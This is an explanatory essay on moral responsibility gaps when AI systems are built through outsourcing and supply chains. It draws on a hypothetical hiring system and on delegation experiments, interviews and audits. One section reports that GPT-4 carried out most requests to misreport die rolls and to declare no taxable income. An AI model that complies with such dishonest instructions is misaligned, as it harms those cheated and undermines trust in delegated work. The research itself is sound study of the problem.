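A separate argument would apply even if one person built, owned and ran the whole system. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we hold people responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. A learning system changes its behaviour in response to data, so its makers and operators may be unable to predict or control it. It would then be unfair to blame them, and the machine cannot be blamed either. Matthias called this the responsibility gap. Gogoshin (2024) reports in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* that Matthias thought the gap threatened "the moral framework of society" and the basis of legal liability.

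Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. The programmers cannot control what the weapon learns, the commanding officer cannot control which target it selects, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. He held that a just war requires someone to answer for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

The hiring system could produce a gap of this kind if it retrained itself every month on the applicants whom recruiters chose to interview. Suppose the vendor tested it at delivery and found no age effect, but one appears in the seventh month. Nobody chose the effect or could have predicted that it would appear then.

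Two thought experiments separate this gap from the problem of many hands. In the first, one person does every job in the project. The panel's voting paradox disappears, because one person who doubts any of the three conditions will not release the system, but the effect in the seventh month can still surprise that person. In the second, fixed rules that anyone can read replace the model. The learning problem disappears, but a panel voting on the rules could still release something that all its members oppose.

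The remedies also differ. Better voting rules and clearer tasks help with the problem of many hands. The owner of a system that keeps learning needs to limit what it can change, test it repeatedly and be able to switch it off.

### How outsourcing adds to the gap

Outsourcing can make a learning system harder to predict than it would be in one company. The client holds the monthly data, but only the vendor knows how the model learns from them, and the vendor may never see the data. If the vendor's contract ends at delivery, it may be nobody's job to repeat the age test. Someone with access to both the data and the model might have foreseen the effect. If so, nobody foresaw it partly because of how the companies divided the work.

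One proposal for filling gaps is to find the people who hold something like a military commander's responsibility for the machine. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, a reply to the philosopher Sven Nyholm, points out that this is hard when the people involved do not belong to one well-integrated organisation. Networks with no clear hierarchy often develop the parts and software of automated cars, so it is hard to settle in advance who is in command. The freight company's project has the same weakness, because the client can dismiss the vendor but cannot give orders to the vendor's engineers or to the model provider.

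*Diffused responsibility*, a paper on AI systems that support doctors' decisions, is more hopeful and argues that using such a system need not create a responsibility gap. It attributes gaps to badly managed diffusion, in which responsibility has spread among so many people that nobody dares to take it or an injured patient cannot establish a claim. This explanation fits most of the outsourced case, since the companies could assign the monthly test to someone. It fits less well where even a team with all the data and full access to the model would have missed the effect.

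### Whether the gaps exist or matter

Daniel Tigard, who coined the term "techno-responsibility gap", argued in 2021 that no such gap exists. People hold one another responsible in several ways, including demanding reasons and imposing sanctions, and when one way is inappropriate, another is often still appropriate. Tigard thinks this practice is flexible enough to extend to new technology. The rejected applicant would seem to gain little from holding the software responsible, but she could reasonably ask the vendor why it let the system retrain without further tests, even if the vendor turned out to have a good answer.

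Johannes Himmelreich argues in a 2019 paper on autonomous weapons that a commander who decides whether and where to use a weapon has some control over whether it does unwarranted harm. The argument for a gap depends on the premise that commanders have no such control. His objection is more persuasive for harms of a familiar kind. The freight company could not predict what would happen in the seventh month, but it knew that hiring systems can learn to disfavour older people, because its own had already done so. Someone who knows that a system's behaviour may change has a reason to watch it, and failing to watch it is an ordinary fault.

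Gogoshin lists Himmelreich and Peter Königs among writers who accept that responsibility gaps exist but do not regard them as a problem. Königs, in a 2022 paper, mainly asks what anyone loses when there is nobody to blame. John Danaher worries that the public looks to the law to satisfy a desire for retribution and will lose trust in it if there is nobody to punish. According to Gogoshin, Königs replies that sanctions can have purely forward-looking purposes and still satisfy the public's desire for justice. For example, a company could pay a penalty that encourages better testing, even if nobody in it deserved to suffer.

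That reply works well for compensation and deterrence, because strict liability could pay the applicant and give the vendor a reason to be careful without a finding of blame. It works less well for people who want an explanation or an apology, though someone can give an explanation without having been at fault. Gogoshin goes further than Königs and doubts that blaming people does much good. On this view, responsibility gaps do arise with AI but are not new, and the people and agendas behind a system deserve more attention than its unpredictability.

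A more modest claim is that some individuals are responsible, but their combined responsibility seems too small for the harm. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024), a survey of the debate, describes such cases, and Himmelreich uses the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as a possible example. Thompson noticed the same mismatch in large disasters. The mismatch matters only if blame ought to add up to the size of the damage, and on Zimmerman's view it doesn't have to. A small oversight that ruins several hundred applications can still be a small moral fault, although the compensation should reflect the full loss.

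### Blame for setting up the arrangement

Many apparent voids disappear when we look at an earlier decision. Braham and van Hees make this point about committees. If the analysis starts with the vote, a member who voted against the result may have an excuse. If it starts with the creation of the committee, the same member may be responsible for having agreed to join, since the vote might not have taken place otherwise. The choice of starting point needs a justification, but in outsourcing there is usually an obvious one, because companies negotiate how to divide the work before they start it, and that is the easiest time to ask who will be able to stop a bad release.

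A manager who sets up a project in which nobody can answer for the result can therefore be to blame for that decision. The manager can foresee the problem without knowing the voting paradox, just by asking what will happen if every party has a serious doubt about a different part of the system.

This reply has limits. On Pettit's account, the employees may not have been able to foresee what their procedure would do, and the same may be true of a small client that signs a vendor's standard terms. Sometimes nobody designed the arrangement, because it grew out of contracts that different people signed in different years. A manager who is to blame for dividing work carelessly is also not automatically to blame for everything that follows. For example, a manager may be at fault for having no monthly test without being at fault for an effect that the test would have missed.

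Institutions can also assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* proposes that they distribute it much as they distribute other benefits and burdens, so that a person is responsible when an institution has fairly made them so. This would supplement ordinary individual responsibility. Fairness is hard to ensure, because a company could name its most junior engineer. The person named should at least have the information and power the job requires.

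The companies could give the outside tester on the release panel a veto. The tester had doubts about how the system treated older applicants, so with a veto in place the system would not have gone live. If the tester had let it through despite those doubts, the tester would have been to blame. A veto would not make the tester a dictator in Braham and van Hees's sense, because the tester could block a release but not force one.

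### Accountability sinks

Companies do not always want to close the gap. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies, a writer and investment bank analyst, uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that separates a decision from anyone who could answer for it. A rule book, an industry's best practice or a computer system can do this. If the 57-year-old applicant telephones the freight company, a recruiter may tell her, truthfully, that the system produced the score and that nobody in the office can change it. Her complaint goes no further, so the people who chose the cut-off never hear that it excluded someone who could do the job.

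Such an arrangement can benefit the people who run it, because they escape blame for unpopular decisions while customers and junior staff deal with the consequences. Pettit had a similar worry about voids. According to Braham and van Hees, he thought that if groups could do harm without any member being responsible, members would have an incentive to organise themselves that way. Outsourcing makes this easy, because the client can refer complaints to the vendor and the vendor can refer them back.

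Managers may benefit from a sink without having created it for that purpose. Davies describes sinks as a feature of large systems that follow their own processes, and many probably begin as attempts to save time or treat everyone alike. Managers' responses to complaints are better evidence of their motives. The freight company could give one recruiter the power to reopen a rejection and print that person's name on the form letter, which would cost little compared with the system itself. A manager who has heard the complaints and still refuses to make this change can no longer claim that the sink is accidental.

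## Whether dividing the work changes how people behave

Accountability sinks matter more if people behave worse when nobody can trace a decision back to them. Economists and psychologists have tested whether they do in experiments that let people delegate a selfish or dishonest act to someone else or to a machine. Other researchers have interviewed developers about the clients and employers they build for.

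### Telling a machine to cheat

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues gave people a chance to lie for money. Each participant watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results, earning 1 cent for each one they reported, 2 cents for each two, and so on up to 6 cents. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

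In the first study, some of the 597 American participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had a simple program report for them, and each had only one way of instructing it. The last column of the table gives a roughly similar decision from the freight company's hiring project.

| Method | What the participant did | Share who stayed honest | Similar decision in hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
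| No delegation | Reported each roll | About 95% | A recruiter rejects an applicant |
| Rules | Wrote down which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% | "Reject anyone who left school before 1985" |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports: honest, partly dishonest or all sixes | About 50% | Choosing which past applications to learn from |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% | "Cut time to hire" |

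In a second study, with 801 participants, people who had access to a program could choose to report the rolls themselves. About half used the program, regardless of how they had to instruct it, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study. Being forced to delegate therefore did not cause the fall in honesty.

Part of the drop to 15% may come from how the researchers counted. The dial had seven settings and only the accuracy end counted as honest, so someone who moved it one notch towards profit was classed as a partial cheat. But the main results held when Köbis and colleagues compared the size of the reported rolls instead. And between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as they could, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a press release about the research from the Max Planck Institute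 for Human Development.

The gap between a gain of 25 cents and the value of a contract may matter less than it seems, because Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond's *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019) pooled 90 experiments of this kind and found that higher stakes hardly changed how much people lied. Behaviour in the die-roll task also predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices. A bigger problem is that nobody loses from a false report except the researchers who pay for it, and Köbis and colleagues used the dial only in this task. Fewer people might turn the dial towards profit if a stranger would lose a job as a result.

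### Why a vague goal makes cheating easier

In Köbis and colleagues' explanation, most people would like the extra money but also want to think of themselves as honest and have others think so. Writing the rule "if the die shows one, report six" makes the lie explicit. A person who instead turns a dial towards profit states no falsehood, because the program works out which rolls to change. That person can then claim to have only wanted a good return.

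One result does not fit this explanation. Written rules leave no room for denial, so people using them should have been about as honest as people reporting in person. Instead, honesty fell from 95% to 75%, which the researchers had not expected. Delegating the act may weaken people's scruples even when the instruction is explicit. Or filling in six rules once may feel like a single lie, while a person who reports the rolls has to lie repeatedly.

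The freight company's head of personnel would probably have refused to write "mark down anyone with a thirty-year career", but setting the goal "cut time to hire" didn't require writing that. In the die-roll task, however, the only way to raise profit is to lie, and anyone who turns the dial can see that, whereas a company can hire faster honestly, for example by arranging interviews sooner. The 15% therefore can't be used to estimate how many clients with vague goals would accept a dishonest method.

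The experiment is more relevant when the client can guess what the shortcut will be. Köbis and colleagues mention rent-setting software marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". The US Department of Justice sued its maker, RealPage, in 2024 over alleged price-fixing. A landlord using such software would not have to phone a rival to agree a rent, an act most landlords would recognise as illegal. Similarly, a benefits agency that orders a system to "reduce fraud", and pays the vendor for each payment stopped, can guess that some honest claimants will lose money.

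A more detailed brief should make this kind of denial harder. If the client has to write down what must not get worse, such as the share of older applicants who get an interview, it can't later say it never thought about it. Köbis and colleagues also recommend avoiding ways of instructing machines that let people claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret their instructions. They did not test whether an extra line in the instructions would have made people more honest.

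### Whether the agent goes along with it

A dishonest instruction does no harm unless a person or machine carries it out. In a later study, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write plain-language instructions for a human agent and for a chatbot, again about reporting die rolls. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, according to the people who wrote them, and people did not ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from humans. Another 975 people then acted as agents and could earn a bonus for following the instructions.

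Human agents carried out 42% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, while GPT-4, the language model in the main comparison, carried out 93%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The researchers repeated the study with a tax task, in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income. A 35% tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross, so cheating now took money from a charity. Human agents carried out 26% of the requests to declare nothing, and GPT-4 carried out 61%.

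The full figures for the tax task, in the working-paper version by Köbis and colleagues, show that people were no more likely than GPT-4 to refuse outright when told to declare no income, but were much more likely to compromise. Given that instruction, 35% of human agents declared all the income, as did GPT-4 in 35% of cases. Another 39% of the human agents declared part of it, which GPT-4 did only 4% of the time.

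The models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024, and their makers have since replaced them, so we can infer little about current systems from the percentages. The findings about safeguards may last longer. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity had little effect on three of the four models. A specific ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instruction, worked best. But people can only ban a specific wrong if they think of it first, and nobody at the freight company had thought about age.

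A vendor's staff might refuse to do what a client with bad intentions wants, or do only half of it, but they can object only while they are building or maintaining the system. A recruiter told to turn away older applicants would have to act on that order for every application, and might refuse at the tenth or the hundredth. Once engineers have delivered software that does the same job, it keeps rejecting older applicants without anyone else having to agree.

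### Hiring someone else to be selfish

Clients also choose their vendors, so they may never meet the people who would have objected. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three laboratory experiments in which people repeatedly divided money with a recipient. Some decided the split themselves, and others hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

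Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) report in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* that participants tended to choose the agents who gave the least. Participants could get stingy behavior without asking for it, by choosing the agent with the better results. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, people chose an agent based on its past die-roll reports. They similarly preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

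These experiments resemble procurement more closely than the dial does. Suppose the freight company compares two vendors. One promises to fill jobs in five weeks on average and has never tested for age effects. The other has tested for them, corrected its scores, and promises seven weeks. A client that looks only at the average will choose the first vendor, and the second may skip the test next time. Competition can drive out careful vendors even if no client asks for anything improper.

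Delegation does not always make people more selfish. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020), people chose whether to divide the money themselves or leave it to an agent. Those who kept the decision gave less than agents did. Perhaps the people who most wanted the money preferred to divide it themselves. If companies behave the same way, a client that is determined to cut corners might keep the work in-house, where no outsider can object or keep records.

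Fernández Domingos and colleagues also found a more hopeful result in a game where group members must pay enough into a common fund to avoid a loss that could affect them all. Delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative. Everyone who delegates in that game has something to lose if the group fails, whereas the freight company lost nothing when its system rejected the 57-year-old applicant. The result may therefore reflect shared risk more than delegation, and it gives some support to rules that make clients pay for the harm their systems do.

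### Who gets the blame

Clients have another reason to delegate if onlookers then blame them less for the outcome. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested this with groups of four. One player could choose between a fair division, which gave everyone 5 points, and an unfair one, which gave 9 points each to that player and a second player and 1 point each to the other two. The first player could also let the second player choose. Afterwards, one of the remaining two players could pay to reduce the others' earnings.

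When the first player delegated the decision and the second chose unfairly, the punishment fell mainly on the second, although the first gained just as much. Avoiding punishment was also a strong motive for delegating. Some of this leniency is reasonable, because delegating leaves open the possibility of a fair result. A client that hires a reputable vendor and tells it to treat applicants fairly has acted better than one that orders discrimination.

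Two other experiments tested cases where that defence is weak. In *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (2011), Lucas Coffman let one player take money from a poorer one either directly or through an intermediary. Third parties punished the taker less when there was an intermediary, even a completely passive one, although the poorer player ended up with less. In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (2013), Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman let one player delegate to a second who could choose only between two unfair divisions, so delegating ruled out a fair result. Players who delegated still received less punishment than those who made an unfair choice themselves, and the powerless second player received more.

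That last result is troubling for outsourcing because a subcontractor whose instructions allow only bad options is in much the same position as the powerless player. So is a recruiter who has to send rejections the system has already decided. These experiments measure whom people choose to punish, which can differ from who deserves it. On Zimmerman's view, involving someone else does not make the first player any less to blame. If he is right, the punishers made a mistake, and a client can benefit from the same mistake by putting a vendor between itself and the people it harms.

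Delegating to a language model may reduce goodwill even less. In one of the experiments in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), people played against opponents whose decisions a model sometimes made. They behaved about as kindly when the opponent had chosen to delegate as when the computer took over at random, scoring 0.53 and 0.55 on an index of prosocial behaviour. When delegation was secret, participants handed over about 41% of their decisions. The study did not test whom people would punish after a serious harm, so it shows only that they did not treat delegation as an offence in itself.

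### What developers say about their clients

None of these experiments involves a software company that could lose a client. The best evidence about such companies comes from interviews. For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 people who develop AI in Australia, seven each from private companies, the public sector and universities. Their "clients" included customers, senior executives and research funders, so the study covers pressure from superiors as well as from outside the organisation.

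The practitioners described clients as having the power and themselves as having the technical knowledge. One said that the firm would advise a client and refuse to do anything illegal, but that "ultimately, it's up to the client". Another said that someone was always "telling you what to do, not how to do it". A third said that accountability never came up with clients, because they did not know enough about the algorithms to ask.

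This division gives each side an excuse, because the client can say it did not choose the method and the developer can say it did not choose the goal. One practitioner described data scientists who are told to maximise profit or clicks, with no moral guidance, and end up placing advertisements on a neo-Nazi site that nobody had meant to support. Like the dial, the order set a goal and left the method to someone else. The practitioners did accept some responsibility for technical choices, and one worried about making trade-offs "naively" without understanding what they meant for other people.

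Developers also pass responsibility on to whoever uses the system. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues interviewed six people at five companies, including a consultancy with more than 100,000 employees, for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019). All six said that considering ethics was useful but that their development practices did not consider it. They mostly understood responsibility as delivering what they had promised the customer or meeting legal requirements. They thought that users should judge the system's suggestions critically, but also that users had little need to see how it worked. Vakkuri and colleagues point out that these beliefs conflict, because users can hardly judge suggestions whose basis they do not understand.

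The six also thought of harm mainly as physical injury, which would exclude harms such as an unfair rejection letter. The one who worked on a medical system felt more personally responsible than the others because its errors could directly affect patients. Six people are too few to show how common these attitudes are, but several of the attitudes also appear in larger studies.

People outside engineering also see the problem. Slota, Fleischmann and colleagues (*Many hands make many fingers to point*, 2023) interviewed 26 people from AI research, law and policy. The interviewees described how spreading the work among many parties makes accountability harder and leaves users without technical knowledge unable to challenge a system that affects them. The researchers conclude that designers should build systems that people can question and adjust. Such a system would have helped the rejected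 applicant only if someone at the freight company had also had the power to act on her challenge.

### Modular work and located accountability

In the most detailed study, *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought someone outside their own team should deal with it.

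One interviewee had built a machine-translation demonstration from existing parts. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, because others had written it, and he did not think it was his job to correct biased translations, because his demonstration was not a finished product. He said the "final responsibility lies at the client's side". To Widder and Nafus, he seemed to be describing how the industry works, not making excuses. He had begun the interview by apologising that his simple project offered so little to discuss.

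They trace this attitude partly to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that people working on one part can ignore the details of the others. Modularity makes large programs manageable, but engineers can come to ignore the people outside their part as well. A technical lead at a firm that made virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad to have programme managers as a "buffer" between the engineers and the users. Another engineer had no time in the working week to think about responsible AI because nobody senior had asked for it.

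As an alternative, Widder and Nafus use an idea from Lucy Suchman, a scholar of technology and work, called **located accountability**. Nobody sees a whole system, so developers can't realistically be expected to predict every use. Each person can still answer for what they can see from their own position, and for their dealings with the people whose work comes before and after theirs. For example, the test lead at the freight company's vendor would have to ask the client what happens to people who score badly, and pass on anything the subcontractor's workers had noticed, but the vendor would not have to imagine every possible misuse of a hiring score.

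The idea fits what the interviews suggest about distance. An engineer on a team that built body-scanning technology said that colleagues scanned one another and talked frankly about how it felt, which made it easier to raise ethical concerns. The medical developer in the earlier study felt more responsible for patients who were easy to picture. If closeness is what matters, the number of companies in a project matters less than whether the people who make decisions ever encounter the people affected. At the freight company, the head of personnel could change the cut-off but never read the rejected applications, while the labelling workers who read the applications had almost no power.

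Close relationships take time, however, and software companies make money by selling the same product many times. The virtual-reality firm had met most of its customers in person, but its technical lead said that this "doesn't scale". Workday could not have that kind of relationship with 11,500 organisations. Widder and Nafus discuss giving up modular development altogether, which would suit a small community project better than a large vendor. They also discuss strengthening the links between companies, which is more realistic. Before signing a contract, even busy customers could routinely ask how a supplier obtained its data, what it paid the people who labelled them, and what the model's known weaknesses are.

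### Saying no to a client

Some developers do resist. One engineer told Widder and Nafus about a prospective client that wanted to track garment workers' movements. Her team normally used computer vision to automate quality control. The client called the job "object tracking", but in its videos she saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and she realised that the system would record their breaks as doing nothing. Nobody on the team wanted the project, so they kept giving other work priority until the client went away.

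Like the human agents who declared part of the income, the team neither obeyed nor refused. By delaying, the engineers avoided an argument with their employer and kept their own work out of a project they thought was wrong, which matters on most accounts of complicity. The delay did much less for the garment workers, because the client may never have learned why the project stalled and could take the same videos to another vendor, whose engineers would have no warning. An open refusal might also have lost the contract, but the client and the engineers' managers would have learned what was wrong with the request.

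Other forms of resistance have more lasting effects. One engineer in the study had been on a team whose software could do face detection, which finds faces in pictures. The team removed parts that would have made it easy to adapt the software for face recognition, which identifies whose faces they are. Customers could still build the missing parts themselves, but it would take more work. At another company, executives cancelled two large contracts over ethical concerns. An engineer on the team agreed with the decision but had no chance to take part in it and learned of it from an announcement.

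Public protest is rarer. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on drone AI for the Pentagon, and Google stopped the project. Orr and Davis call the case an anomaly. The signatories worked for one large employer that cared about its reputation. A freelancer has no colleagues to sign with and may lose the next job as well as the current one. Freelancers probably object less often, although none of these interview studies compares them with employees.

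Commercial pressure may lead a vendor to keep quiet about ethical concerns even when no client has asked it to. One engineer told Widder and Nafus that raising ethical questions with every customer would create a bottleneck when the company was already losing customers. Concern for reputation can have the opposite effect. Another engineer's company cancelled a contract after the press reported how the customer was using its software, and explained that public opinion affects profits. Such concern helps when a harm is newsworthy, but no reporter was covering the freight company's rejections.

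Companies also leave difficult questions to the people with the least power to act on the answers. On one team in the study, a contractor wrote the first model card, a document describing a model's purpose and limits. Another contractor, temporarily assigned to a different team, complained of having to do the ethics tasks that team had left undone. Contractors can record that nobody has tested for age effects, but they are poorly placed to delay a launch until someone does. The company gets a completed form, but the process may not change the system.

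### Experiments without vendors, interviews without comparisons

Interviewees may make themselves look better than they are, or describe the rare times they objected and forget the many times they didn't. This is less of a worry for unflattering statements, such as the admission that nobody had time for ethics. The lack of a comparison group is a harder problem. The translation engineer might have shown just as little interest in bias if the final client had been another department of the same company. Orr and Davis even count senior executives as clients, and the practitioners they interviewed deferred to executives too, so some of what looks like an effect of outsourcing may come from having a boss.

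The experiments can show that delegation changes behaviour because they compare people who delegate with people who do not, but their participants are strangers who divide small sums and never meet again. A real vendor may want to keep a client for years, which gives it a reason to please the client and also a reason to warn the client of a scandal. Since the interviews, which took place before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, more vendors have come to build on another company's general-purpose model. Developers therefore have one more party to blame, but no one can tell from these interviews whether they now shift blame more often.

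A study of real clients and vendors could fill much of this gap. Researchers could hire several hundred freelance developers to build a small hiring tool from the same data. Half would receive a brief that asked only for speed, and half would receive the same brief with an added sentence saying that the tool must not disadvantage older applicants. Researchers could then count how many developers in each group tested the tool for age bias, how many raised a concern without prompting, and how many delivered a tool that marked down applicants with long careers. They would also need to give both briefs to developers inside a company, to separate the effect of outsourcing from the effect of having a boss.

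## Whether anyone in the chain knows enough to answer for the result

Many of the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed left harms for someone else in the chain to deal with. Engineers who do this assume that someone else can see the harm, but perhaps nobody can. If the client sees only scores and the vendor sees only test results, it may be unfair to blame either for missing what happened to applicants. Whether it is unfair depends on what each could have found out and how much effort that would have taken.

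### A fairness test at one cut-off

Before delivery, the freight company's vendor compared the scores of men and women. Suppose the company is American and the vendor used the four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines. To apply it, the vendor divides the less successful group's selection rate by the more successful group's. If the result is below 0.8, the employer has to show that the procedure is job-related and necessary for the business, as Sharma and Molamohammadi explain in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*.

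The vendor ran its test at the default cut-off of 60, and the client later raised the cut-off to 75. The table shows the results for 1,000 men and 1,000 women.

| Cut-off | Men who pass | Women who pass | Ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (vendor's test) | 600 (60%) | 500 (50%) | 0.83 | Pass |
| 75 (client's setting) | 300 (30%) | 180 (18%) | 0.60 | Fail |

At a cut-off of 75, the system would have had to let through 240 women to reach a ratio of 0.8. The model did not change, but a higher cut-off admits only the top of each group's scores, where a modest gap between the groups makes a larger proportional difference than in the middle. If each group's scores follow a bell curve that fits these rates, the ratio is already below 0.8 at a cut-off of 63.

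Nobody knew that the system had begun to fail the test. The vendor knew the ratio at the old cut-off of 60 but had not heard about the new cut-off. The client knew the new cut-off but had never seen a ratio. The model provider and the labelling subcontractor knew neither.

Both the vendor and the client could have found out, though. The vendor had made the cut-off adjustable and could have calculated the ratio at every cut-off from the scores it already had, probably in a few minutes. The client could have asked the vendor before changing the setting, or counted the men and women it rejected in the following month. Each company lacked half of the relevant information but could easily have obtained it, so neither has much of an excuse.

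Ignorance becomes a more plausible excuse as more companies supply parts of a system. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe a program that extracts facts from CVs, another that ranks applicants, and a cut-off set by the employer. Each part may look unbiased when tested alone, yet the combination can discriminate. The suppliers may also define fairness differently. One might hide applicants' sex from its program while another tries to select men and women at equal rates, and the combined system may meet neither standard.

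In one hypothetical case, the vendor of a hiring platform buys the specialist firm that supplies the platform's matching model. The model in use is no longer the version described in the fairness documents. When a recruiter notices that the platform is filtering out some groups more than others, nobody can tell whether the problem began before the purchase, resulted from it, or came from the employer's own settings.

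Sharma and Molamohammadi conclude that no single party could audit the whole system even if everyone cooperated. That may be true, but cooperating companies could audit it together by pooling what they have, running the same thousand applications through the assembled system and changing one component at a time. Trade secrecy and missing records of old versions usually prevent this. Both result from companies' decisions, so they excuse the companies less than a technical limit would.

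### Components as services and the accountability horizon

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, explain why the relevant information is so often split between companies. Software vendors in the 1990s typically built other firms' components into one finished product, whereas today's developers often rent components as online services. In the freight company's case, the vendor's software might send each application to the model provider's computers and receive a result. The provider keeps the model, can change or withdraw it, and may never learn that its customer is using it for hiring. Cobbe and colleagues note that providers of such services usually do few checks on who their customers are or what they intend to do.

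A company in such a chain knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms they deal with. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of this knowledge the **accountability horizon**. The chain can also change from one use to the next. For example, a camera system might send an image to another company's face recognition service only if it detects a face.

Risks are hard to assess in advance because each company sees only part of the chain. A provider cannot list the dangers of uses it doesn't know about, and its customers cannot examine how it trained the model. Cobbe and colleagues think that often nobody knows enough about both how a system was made and how it is used to assess its risks reliably. They therefore doubt that risk assessment suits these chains at all.

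This seems too pessimistic about how much companies can know about results, as opposed to causes. The freight company could see whom it was rejecting, even though it could not see how the provider had trained the model. The horizon is a decent excuse for being unable to explain a harm, but a much weaker one for failing to notice it. Cobbe and colleagues also argue from the structure of the industry without counting cases, so it is unclear how many harms nobody could have foreseen.

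Renting out a component also weakens the supplier's excuse. A firm that runs the model on its own computers can watch for misuse, announce changes and restore an older version, whereas a firm that sold a program on a disc in 1996 had little control over it afterwards. According to Cobbe and colleagues, providers reserve wide powers over their services in their contracts while disclaiming legal accountability for what happens through them. It seems that a supplier that keeps this control should also keep the duty to warn.

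### Tracing and repairing a fault

After people notice a harm, someone still has to find its cause and correct it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypothetical hospital to show how hard this can be. One company's software turns doctors' speech into text for patients' records. Another's reads those records and estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A third company runs the records platform that connects the two systems.

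The speech company releases an update that is more accurate overall but worse at recognising a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. The sepsis estimates become less reliable, doctors respond too slowly to some high-risk patients, and several hospitals drop the sepsis product. The speech company and the maker of the sepsis product may never have heard of each other.

A bad estimate is hard to trace to its cause because a risk score that is too low might come from a misheard word, a missing blood test or a flaw in the sepsis model. Mistakes in the records can also become training data for later models, so correcting the speech software might not remove all the effects of its error. Hopkins and colleagues describe the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another and injured people may be passed from one support desk to the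 next.

In their account, redress must be feasible, and anyone whose help it requires must agree to give it or be compelled to. A hospital can stop the harm by switching off the sepsis product, but only the speech company can repair the speech model. Buying a rival sepsis product may not help if it relies on the same faulty records.

Hopkins and colleagues also compare ways of organising the market. If one company owned all three products, it could repair the fault more easily but would have little reason to admit it. If each product came from a separate company, hospitals could switch suppliers, but the suppliers might not know about one another. An independent records platform connected to a single maker of both models could detect changes in either model's output and warn the hospitals. These predictions come from a thought experiment, and the incentives could differ in a real market.

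The speech company in the example also failed in a more ordinary way, by not testing whether its update worked for doctors with different accents. Speech software predictably has trouble with accents, and hospitals employ doctors from many countries, so the company could have seen the need for this test without knowing about the sepsis product.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

A fault in a widely used component can affect many systems at once. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* gives the best recent picture of how widely companies share suppliers. It used a language model to extract business relationships from news reports, press releases and company blogs published between November 2022 and October 2026. Among 3,677 companies with ties to other companies, the best-connected tenth accounted for about 80% of all ties, about 85% of those involving models and 71% of those involving data. Concentration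 has tended to rise even as more companies have joined the network.

These figures count publicly reported relationships, not market shares. The researchers began their search with 36 large model providers, so those companies and their partners are bound to look prominent. A small labelling firm with private contracts would probably not appear.

Some of the recorded ties show how a buyer can lose track of a supplier within a few steps. IBM has rented models from OpenAI when its clients' applications needed larger ones. A client that commissions such an application is two steps from OpenAI, which trained the model, and three from OpenAI's data suppliers.

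Concentration could make knowledge easier to share, because a few dozen suppliers could publish test results that thousands of vendors need. But a supplier with thousands of customers loses little by ignoring questions from one of them. Cobbe and colleagues argue that power is generally unequal in this way, since customers usually depend on a provider far more than it depends on any of them.

### Who writes the instructions for data work

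AI companies are also clients, paying outside firms and workers to label data, rate a model's answers, test the model and build tasks for it to practise on. This work shapes what the model learns. If raters follow instructions to prefer confident answers, for example, the model may learn to sound sure when it should not.

The people who apply a label rarely decide what it means. For *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) studied three online platforms used by workers in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina, examining 210 instruction documents and interviewing 55 workers, managers and clients. Clients used the instructions to impose their own ways of classifying the data. One task required workers to sort texts into "Sexually Explicit, Suggestive, Non-Sexual", so a worker who thought a text fitted none of these still had to choose one. Workers who badly needed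 the income had little choice but to obey, and some documents included threats of a ban or loss of payment. Workers also learned little about the systems they were helping to build.

Miceli and Posada did their fieldwork between 2019 and 2021, but later research suggests that control over instructions has not changed much. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) reports that small groups of researchers and AI practitioners still write most labelling instructions, and that people treat these instructions as "indisputable". *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on labelling, adds that teams often fail to report subjective decisions, such as how they grouped people by race. A company that later buys the data without knowing about these decisions cannot question them.

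The review also notes that volunteers often label specialist data more accurately than paid workers who risk losing their payment. Volunteers may care more about the subject. But the threat of non-payment could also keep useful information from the client, because a worker who expects a penalty for disagreeing will probably give the expected label and not mention any doubts.

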